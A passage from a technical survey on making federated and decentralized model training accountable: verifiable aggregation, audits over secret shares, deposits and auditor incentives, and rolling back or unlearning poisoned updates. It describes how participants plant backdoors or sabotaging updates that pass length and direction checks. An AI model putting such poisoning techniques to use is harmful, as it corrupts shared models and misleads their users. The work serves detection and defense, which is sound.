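where x₁ to x_d are the values in the update and B is the limit. Because the servers hold shares that wrap around at a large number, a cheater might try to make the sum of squares wrap around as well. If numbers wrapped around at 101, the update (10, 1, 1) would have a squared length of 102 but appear to have one of 1. PINE includes a separate check against this.

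### Naming the sender of an invalid update

A failed check does not always show who was at fault. In Elsa, an earlier two-server protocol, an honest server cannot tell whether a participant sent bad data or the other server falsely reported a failure. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) addresses this by having the parties sign what they send before the servers combine anything. If someone then halts the protocol, the signed messages show which participant or server was responsible.

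In TAPAS, participant i encrypts its update xᵢ as

yᵢ = A · sᵢ + eᵢ + Δ · xᵢ

where A is a public matrix, sᵢ a short secret key, eᵢ a little random noise and Δ a large scaling factor. One server receives yᵢ and the other receives only sᵢ. The second server adds up the keys and passes on the total, which is all the first server needs:

Σyᵢ − A · Σsᵢ = Δ · Σxᵢ + Σeᵢ

Dividing by Δ and rounding removes the noise. The second server can be an inexpensive computer because its traffic depends on the number of participants but not on the number of weights. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report that TAPAS was 17.5 times faster than Elsa for updates with 262,144 values.

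Sometimes even taking part in a round is confidential. VeilFL lets registered participants submit updates anonymously and identifies them only after repeated faults. Each participant has a secret number u and attaches two values derived from it to every update:

- a pseudonym that stays the same within a round but changes between rounds, which exposes anyone who submits twice
- an encrypted tracing handle U = gᵘ, where g is a public number

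If an update breaks the length limit or a participant submits twice, a committee decrypts the handle. The handle does not identify the participant, but it is the same every time, so a public log can count the faults. After a set number of faults, a separate committee uses its secret key κ to compute

J = U^κ = (g^κ)ᵘ

The registration office has a list of these J values with the participants' names. The delay protects honest participants, who may exceed the limit by accident. Mishra and colleagues measured 2.1 milliseconds to create a submission and 3.0 to check it, not counting the time for PINE, which VeilFL uses for the length check. Each committee's decision took less than 4.3 milliseconds to compute.

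Anyone can verify from the public log that a participant submitted twice. For an update that was too long, the log contains only the signatures of the two servers that rejected it, because repeating the check would require the private shares. Everyone else has to trust that the servers are honest and do not collude.

### Arc's audits inside secure computation

An auditor may have reason to examine private data long after training, for example when a bank's model makes a suspicious decision. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that runs such an audit without showing the data to anyone. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate with secret shares and reveal only the final result.

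Arc commits everyone to their data in three stages:

1. **Training.** Each data owner publishes a commitment to its dataset. The machines train the model on shares of the data, commit to the model and to the random numbers used, and jointly sign all the commitments. Each data owner checks that its own commitment is on the list and signs too.
2. **Use.** A client who asks the model for a prediction gets a receipt that adds commitments to the question and the answer.
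3. **Audit.** The client presents the receipt. The model's owner and the data owners supply the model and the data again as shares, and the machines check them against the commitments before starting the audit. If the data of one owner does not match, Arc names that owner.

Recomputing an ordinary hash on shares would take a long time, so Arc treats the data x₁ to x_d as the coefficients of a polynomial:

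g(β) = x₁β + x₂β² + … + x_dβᵈ

The commitment fixes this polynomial. During the audit, the machines draw a random β, evaluate g(β) on the shares, and have the owner prove that the committed polynomial has the same value there. For the data (3, 1, 4) and β = 2, the value is 6 + 4 + 32 = 42. An owner who changed the 1 to a 2 would get 46. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than d points, so when β is drawn from a very large range, substituted data will almost certainly fail the check. Adding a random number to the result keeps it from revealing anything about the data.

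The audit can calculate how strongly each training example influenced a prediction, or only how strongly each owner's data did. To measure one owner's influence, the machines make the model unlearn that owner's data and check whether the suspicious prediction weakens. Only the client who requested the audit learns the result. The result can still reveal something about the data, so Arc permits only approved kinds of audit, and only for predictions the model actually made.

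Lycklama and colleagues measured how much time the commitments and checks added to training on three machines in a local network. They assumed that the machines followed the protocol, and they extrapolated the figures for BERT, a language model, from a shorter test.

| Model | Weights | Secure training | Added by Arc | Added with an ordinary hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes |
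| Handwritten digits | 431,000 | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| BERT, fine-tuned on 2,500 examples | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

The client's receipt is only 720 bytes. Finding the most influential training examples for a CIFAR-10 prediction took about 12 minutes, or 50 minutes with protection against a machine that breaks the protocol. With that protection and simulated long-distance connections, it took about 54 hours. The paper gives no timings for the audit that attributes a prediction to a data owner.

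Arc adds little overhead to secure training, but secure training is extremely slow. Without it, a single GPU can fine-tune BERT on 2,500 examples in minutes. Most federated systems avoid this slowdown by having participants train on their own machines.

### Scoring hidden updates

For those systems, a private audit based on the FLForensics score might take fewer resources. Computing the score only requires multiplying the values in an update by known numbers and adding the results, which two servers can do separately on their shares of the update.

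In the earlier example with two weights, the gradient was (−2, −1), and attacker C changed the weights by (0.5, 0), which gave it a score of 1.0. Suppose one server holds the share (0.3, 0.7) and the other holds (0.2, −0.7). They compute 1.3 and −0.3, which add up to 1.0, so they would learn C's score without learning its update.

None of the work discussed here tests this combination. The servers would have to store their shares for the whole run, and VeilFL's practice of binding participants to a hash of each share would prevent them from substituting a different share later. The servers would also have to limit the number of inputs they investigate, because each score gives them one equation about the update, and with as many independent equations as weights they could solve for the update.

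### The state of proofs in 2026

Rizzini and colleagues compare 13 systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware to make federated learning verifiable. The table shows four of the properties they examine, how many systems at least partly cover each one, and the overhead per round in one example.

| Property | Systems | Example | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant committed to its dataset | 2 | Small network for digits | 0.03 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
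| The participant trained as agreed | 6 | GPT-2, with trusted hardware | 14 minutes | Not reported |
| The update obeys set limits | 5 | ResNet-20 | 76 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| The server combined the updates correctly | 10 | ResNet-18, 32 participants | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

These figures come from different hardware and are only roughly comparable. Most of the research deals with the server's arithmetic, and checking that does not show whether the participants' updates were sound. Committing to a dataset takes almost no time, yet only two systems include it. Proofs of the training itself would be the most useful for attribution, but those that rely on cryptography alone are still limited to small models. The GPT-2 system depends on a type of protected hardware that is not yet commercially available.

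### Harmful updates that satisfy every rule

A freeloader can pass any limit on length without doing any work by sending a list of zeros. In the three-participant example, a saboteur can send −5 instead of 4, which reduces the average to zero and stops the weight from changing.

Checking the direction of each update would catch the −5. Zeng and colleagues have the server reject any update that points away from a gradient it computes on a small clean dataset. Their server sees all updates but publishes masked versions so that outsiders can verify the rejections. The mask is weak because it multiplies all the values in an update by the same number and randomly changes their signs. Anyone could still work out the age of 60 and the blood pressure of 140 from the hospital's three slopes.

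A backdoor can pass both tests. Baruch and colleagues planted one with shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations from an honest average, so the update points in broadly the right direction. It will usually be shorter than an honest update, which contains a full standard deviation of random noise in every weight. It will therefore pass any limit that honest participants can meet, and VeilFL's guarantees explicitly exclude harmful updates within the limit.

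A proof of the entire training computation would stop participants from inventing such updates. It would not stop them from training on poisoned data, as Rizzini and colleagues point out. If the poisoned data plants a backdoor and secure aggregation hides the update, the group may have no reason to suspect the sender until someone triggers the backdoor.

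## Identity, penalties and repair after a culprit is found

When a replay shows that C should have sent 4 instead of 13, the signed log entry proves that someone with C's signing key committed to the wrong number, but not who did it or why. C may be a saboteur, but Haeberlen and colleagues also list hardware failures, wrong settings and intruders who exploit an unpatched security hole. An intruder can sign false updates with an honest owner's key.

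Excluding the key immediately makes sense in all these cases because it limits the damage. Permanent bans and fines are harder to justify. The victim of a break-in needs a new key, and the owner of a defective GPU should be able to return after replacing it. At ByteDance's rate of one silent-error incident per two million GPU-hours, a run the size of Covenant-72B, which used roughly 400,000 GPU-hours, would have an average of 0.2 incidents. If each incident spoiled one update and audits covered 5% of updates, the chance of convicting an honest participant would be about 1% for the whole run. That chance would be higher if participants used badly maintained home computers or if a defective GPU erred repeatedly.

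### The price of a new identity

A ban achieves little if the culprit can come back under another name. In the 1.2-billion-weight run that Lidin and colleagues describe, anyone with an internet connection could register without approval or identification. Open registration also exposes a run to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many participants.

The strictest remedy is to admit only participants on an approved list, as BTARD's basic version does. Somebody has to check that the names on the list belong to different parties, and strangers cannot take part.

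Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers earn admission through computation. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes signed hashes of them, but the group leaves these gradients out of the average. The newcomer may not average other participants' slices or serve as a validator until randomly chosen validators have approved T of its gradients. Afterwards, a single missing or false hash leads to a ban. The group considers at most half as many newcomers as it has trusted members, and the rest wait in a queue.

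This makes it unprofitable to split one GPU between two identities. If the GPU works for one identity with probability r and for the other with probability 1 − r, the expected number that gain trust is

rᵀ + (1 − r)ᵀ

With T = 10 and an even split, that is 0.002, compared with 1 if the GPU serves a single identity. An attacker's influence therefore depends on its computing power, not on how many identities it uses.

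The rule still lets a banned attacker return after another probation. With n participants, k validators per step and a dishonest share δ, collecting T approvals from honest validators takes about

T · n / (k(1 − δ))

steps. For 16 participants, 7 of them dishonest, two validators and T = 10, this is 142 steps of honest work, after which a persistent attacker gets about 14 false updates into the run before the next ban. Accomplices among the validators shorten the wait, and the computing power they save by not checking can support extra identities. Gorbunov and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and have no convergence proof for it. They recommend making the probation long enough for the model to recover from the previous attack. In their tests, a tenth of the total training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery.

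A group can also demand a deposit for every identity and confiscate it after a proven fault. On Bittensor, the blockchain platform behind the 1.2-billion-weight run, validators put up such a deposit, but the participants who send updates do not. The run instead discourages duplicate identities by making each participant's payment proportional to the square of the difference between their score and the lowest score. Ten GPUs that together scored 10 above the minimum would earn a payment proportional to 100, while ten separate participants who each scored 1 above it would earn only a tenth as much in total. This works on people who want the money, but a saboteur may not care about it.

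### How large a deposit must be

Let p be the probability that the group detects a false update, G what the cheater gains if it does not, and S the deposit. Cheating loses money in expectation if

p · S > (1 − p) · G

In BTARD's test with two validators, the chance of detection was 7%, so the deposit S must exceed (0.93/0.07) · G, or 13.3 times the gain G. A freeloader's gain is roughly the cost of the work it skipped, so its deposit must be worth more than 13 honest updates. If the chance of detection is 3.5%, as estimated for a run like Covenant-72B, the deposit must be worth about 28 updates, or nine hours of computation on a participant's eight GPUs.

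The same deposit also deters persistent cheating, because a cheater gets an average of (1 − p)/p = 13.3 false updates past the audits before losing S. If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, as with saved electricity, S must exceed G/p, or 14.3 times the gain. The group must hold the deposit until the audit and any dispute are over, so that the cheater can't withdraw it and leave.

Withholding pay can replace part of the deposit. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse a trainer who receives a reward only if randomly chosen stages of the work pass replay. Suppose the work has 1,000 stages, the reward is twice the cost of computing, the verifier is honest and no other trainer competes for the reward. By their theorem, checking 16 stages then makes honesty the most profitable choice without any deposit. With a deposit equal to the reward,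 checking one stage is enough. In a shared run, the group could likewise delay payment for each update by some rounds, though a newcomer would have little pay to lose.

These calculations assume that the cheater wants to save work or earn money. For a saboteur, G is the value it places on the damage. With p = 0.07, a deposit of $1,000 deters only saboteurs who value a successful false update at less than $75. A competitor who would pay $10,000 to harm the model would attack even if detection were certain, as long as the update took effect before the audit. Raising the deposit to $10,000 would keep out honest participants with little money and increase the loss for anyone with a defective GPU.

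### Why auditors may stop checking

The value of p depends on auditors checking the updates. If half of the honest auditors approved updates without checking them, p would fall from 7% to 3.5% and the required deposit would double.

*It Takes Two*, by Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), analyses why auditors stop checking when cheating is rare, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. No system of payments can make honesty the best choice for both the auditors and those they audit at once if auditors can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking has a cost.

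A reward for valid accusations does not solve this. If a share ε of updates is false and a check costs c, the reward must exceed c/ε for checking to be worthwhile. When one update in 1,000 is false, that is 1,000 times the cost of a check, and the required reward rises further if it deters cheating and makes false updates rarer. If the reward comes from the culprit's deposit, a cheater could also recover the deposit by accusing itself under a second identity, unless the group keeps part of it.

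Planted errors give auditors something to find even when nobody cheats. In a shared run, however, a planted false update would damage the model unless the group removed it in time. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with harmless deviations called flags. The trainer computes a secret selection of stages correctly, but with one of two alternative random seeds. It publishes a hash of the selection when it submits the finished work, before the verifiers choose which stages to check. A verifier that replays a stage and gets a different result must find which alternative seed reproduces the trainer's result. It earns a reward for the right answer and pays a penalty for a wrong one. Flags could also work in BTARD, where the seed determines the batch and a flagged gradient would be as useful as any other.

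In the tests, 20% of the stages carried flags. At that rate, the proposed reward for finding a flag is more than 11 times the cost of a replay. On average, a verifier therefore earns at least 2.2 times the cost of a replay per stage and runs at most 1.2 replays.

A cheating trainer can also declare a false stage to be a flag and hope that the verifiers guess the same seed. With five honest verifiers, the majority exposes such a stage only half the time. If two of the five are accomplices, the chance falls to one in eight. The scheme also pays five verifiers for the same checks and needs most of them to be honest.

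*It Takes Two* combines flags with payments that depend on how an auditor's report compares with the others' reports. Nobody has to know the correct answer to calculate the payments. Under these rules, an auditor who doesn't check cannot expect a profit if the others are honest. Rewarding agreement alone would not achieve this, because all the auditors could report "success" without checking.

### Why a false update cannot simply be subtracted

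Banning C does not repair the model. The auditor knows that C sent 13 when it should have sent 4, but reversing that difference may not repair the model either. Suppose the honest slopes at weight w are 10(w − 0.3) for A, 10(w − 0.2) for B and 10(w − 0.1) for C, which gives 2, 3 and 4 at w = 0.50, as before. C cheats only in the first round, and the step size is 0.01.

| | C sends 13 in round 1 | C sends 4 in round 1 |
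|---|---|---|
| Weight after round 1 | 0.440 | 0.470 |
| Average slope in round 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.416 | 0.443 |

C's false slope moved the weight 0.03 too far. Adding 0.03 back after the second round gives 0.446 instead of the correct 0.443, because everyone computed the second round's slopes from the damaged weight. The gap between the two columns shrinks by a tenth per round as honest training corrects the error. Seven or more rounds after the attack, adding 0.03 leaves the weight further from its correct value than doing nothing. In a neural network the gap can also grow, and nobody can predict from the false update how it will change.

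*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens if a server discards the culprits' updates and reapplies everyone else's stored updates from the beginning. The resulting models were hardly better than guessing, because the honest updates had been corrections to a poisoned model and did not fit the clean one.

### Rolling back

The reliable repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and retrain without the culprit. If an audit exposes a false update right after it enters the model, the group loses one round of training. If the culprit had been cheating for longer, the group must decide how far back to go. The audit proves only that one update was false, and participants may already have deleted the private state needed to check earlier ones.

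A cautious group would roll the model back to the last audit the culprit passed. With one audit per 20 updates, that is 20 rounds earlier on average, or about seven hours of training in a run like Covenant-72B. The group would discard about 340 updates, so a confiscated deposit worth 28 updates would cover 8% of the loss. This starting point is safe only if the auditor was honest.

Restoring the shared weights is easy if the group has kept its checkpoints and updates. The participants' optimizer states and error-feedback buffers are harder to restore, because saving them every round takes too much storage. Rounds in which everyone resets this state would be convenient points to return to.

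If a user discovers a backdoor months later and the group traces it to an early participant, rolling back may mean repeating most of the run. BTARD instead continues training after the bans. This restored accuracy in experiments, but it would not reliably remove a backdoor, since honest data rarely contains the trigger.

### Cheaper recovery in federated learning

FedRecover estimates what honest participants would have sent if the model had been clean. It takes a stored update and corrects it for the difference between the old and new weights:

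estimated update = stored update + H · (new weights − old weights)

H describes how the participant's gradient changes with the weights. In the three-participant example H is 10, so the second round's average slope of 2.4 becomes 2.4 + 10 · (0.47 − 0.44) = 2.7, which is exact. For a neural network, the server can only approximate H from earlier differences. To keep errors from building up, participants compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

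In a test with handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1% with a 7% error rate on normal images, the same as retraining from scratch, and saved participants 88% of the work. The server needed at most 200 GB of storage in the experiments, but it also had to estimate participants' model updates.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* that this extra work can outweigh the savings. Their method, FAUN, starts from the poisoned model. It averages each culprit's last ten updates, uses a small clean dataset to find the most harmful direction near that average, and tries to remove that direction from the model during ten rounds of honest training. Another 40 normal rounds follow. The printed formula has the same sign as an ordinary training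 step, which would repeat the attack, so the program presumably follows the description in the text instead.

FAUN was compared with FedRecover and with FedEraser and Crab, which both combine stored updates with some retraining. Six of the 20 participants were malicious, and the task was again to recognise digits.

| Method | Accuracy after repairing general sabotage | Backdoor success after repair | Time |
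|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 124 seconds |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 338 to 376 seconds |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 seconds |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 490 seconds |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 744 to 790 seconds |

FAUN ran for 50 rounds and the others for 200, which explains much of its advantage. It needs a correct list of culprits and clean data that resembles the participants' data. *FedUP* (2025), which removes malicious contributions by pruning the model, also depends on a separate detector. Even if one known trigger has a low success rate, the model may have other backdoors.

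### Removal from language models

Exact removal has worked for language models on a small scale. Abdullah X (*Unlearning at Scale*, 2025) continued the training of existing models on one GPU and logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes. To remove some of the examples, the system returned to a checkpoint from before their first use and replayed the training from there with those examples' contribution set to zero. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the resulting weights and optimizer state matched, bit for bit, those of a separate run without the examples.

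The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training, because the deleted 5% of examples were scattered through the run. If m harmful examples fall at random points, the share of the run to be repeated is on average about

m / (m + 1)

even with a checkpoint just before the first one. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. A participant that contributed false updates in many rounds causes the same problem. In a shared run, all the remaining participants would also have to compute their updates again, which Abdullah X's experiments on a single GPU did not test.

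Approximate methods avoid the replay by training the model to forget particular material, but this can damage other abilities. According to *FIT to Forget* (2026), repeated requests to forget overlapping text can push the probabilities of common words towards zero until the model fails more generally. Neither this paper nor the work on recovery methods for federated learning shows that a group can remove one participant's updates from a large language model without repeating the training that followed.
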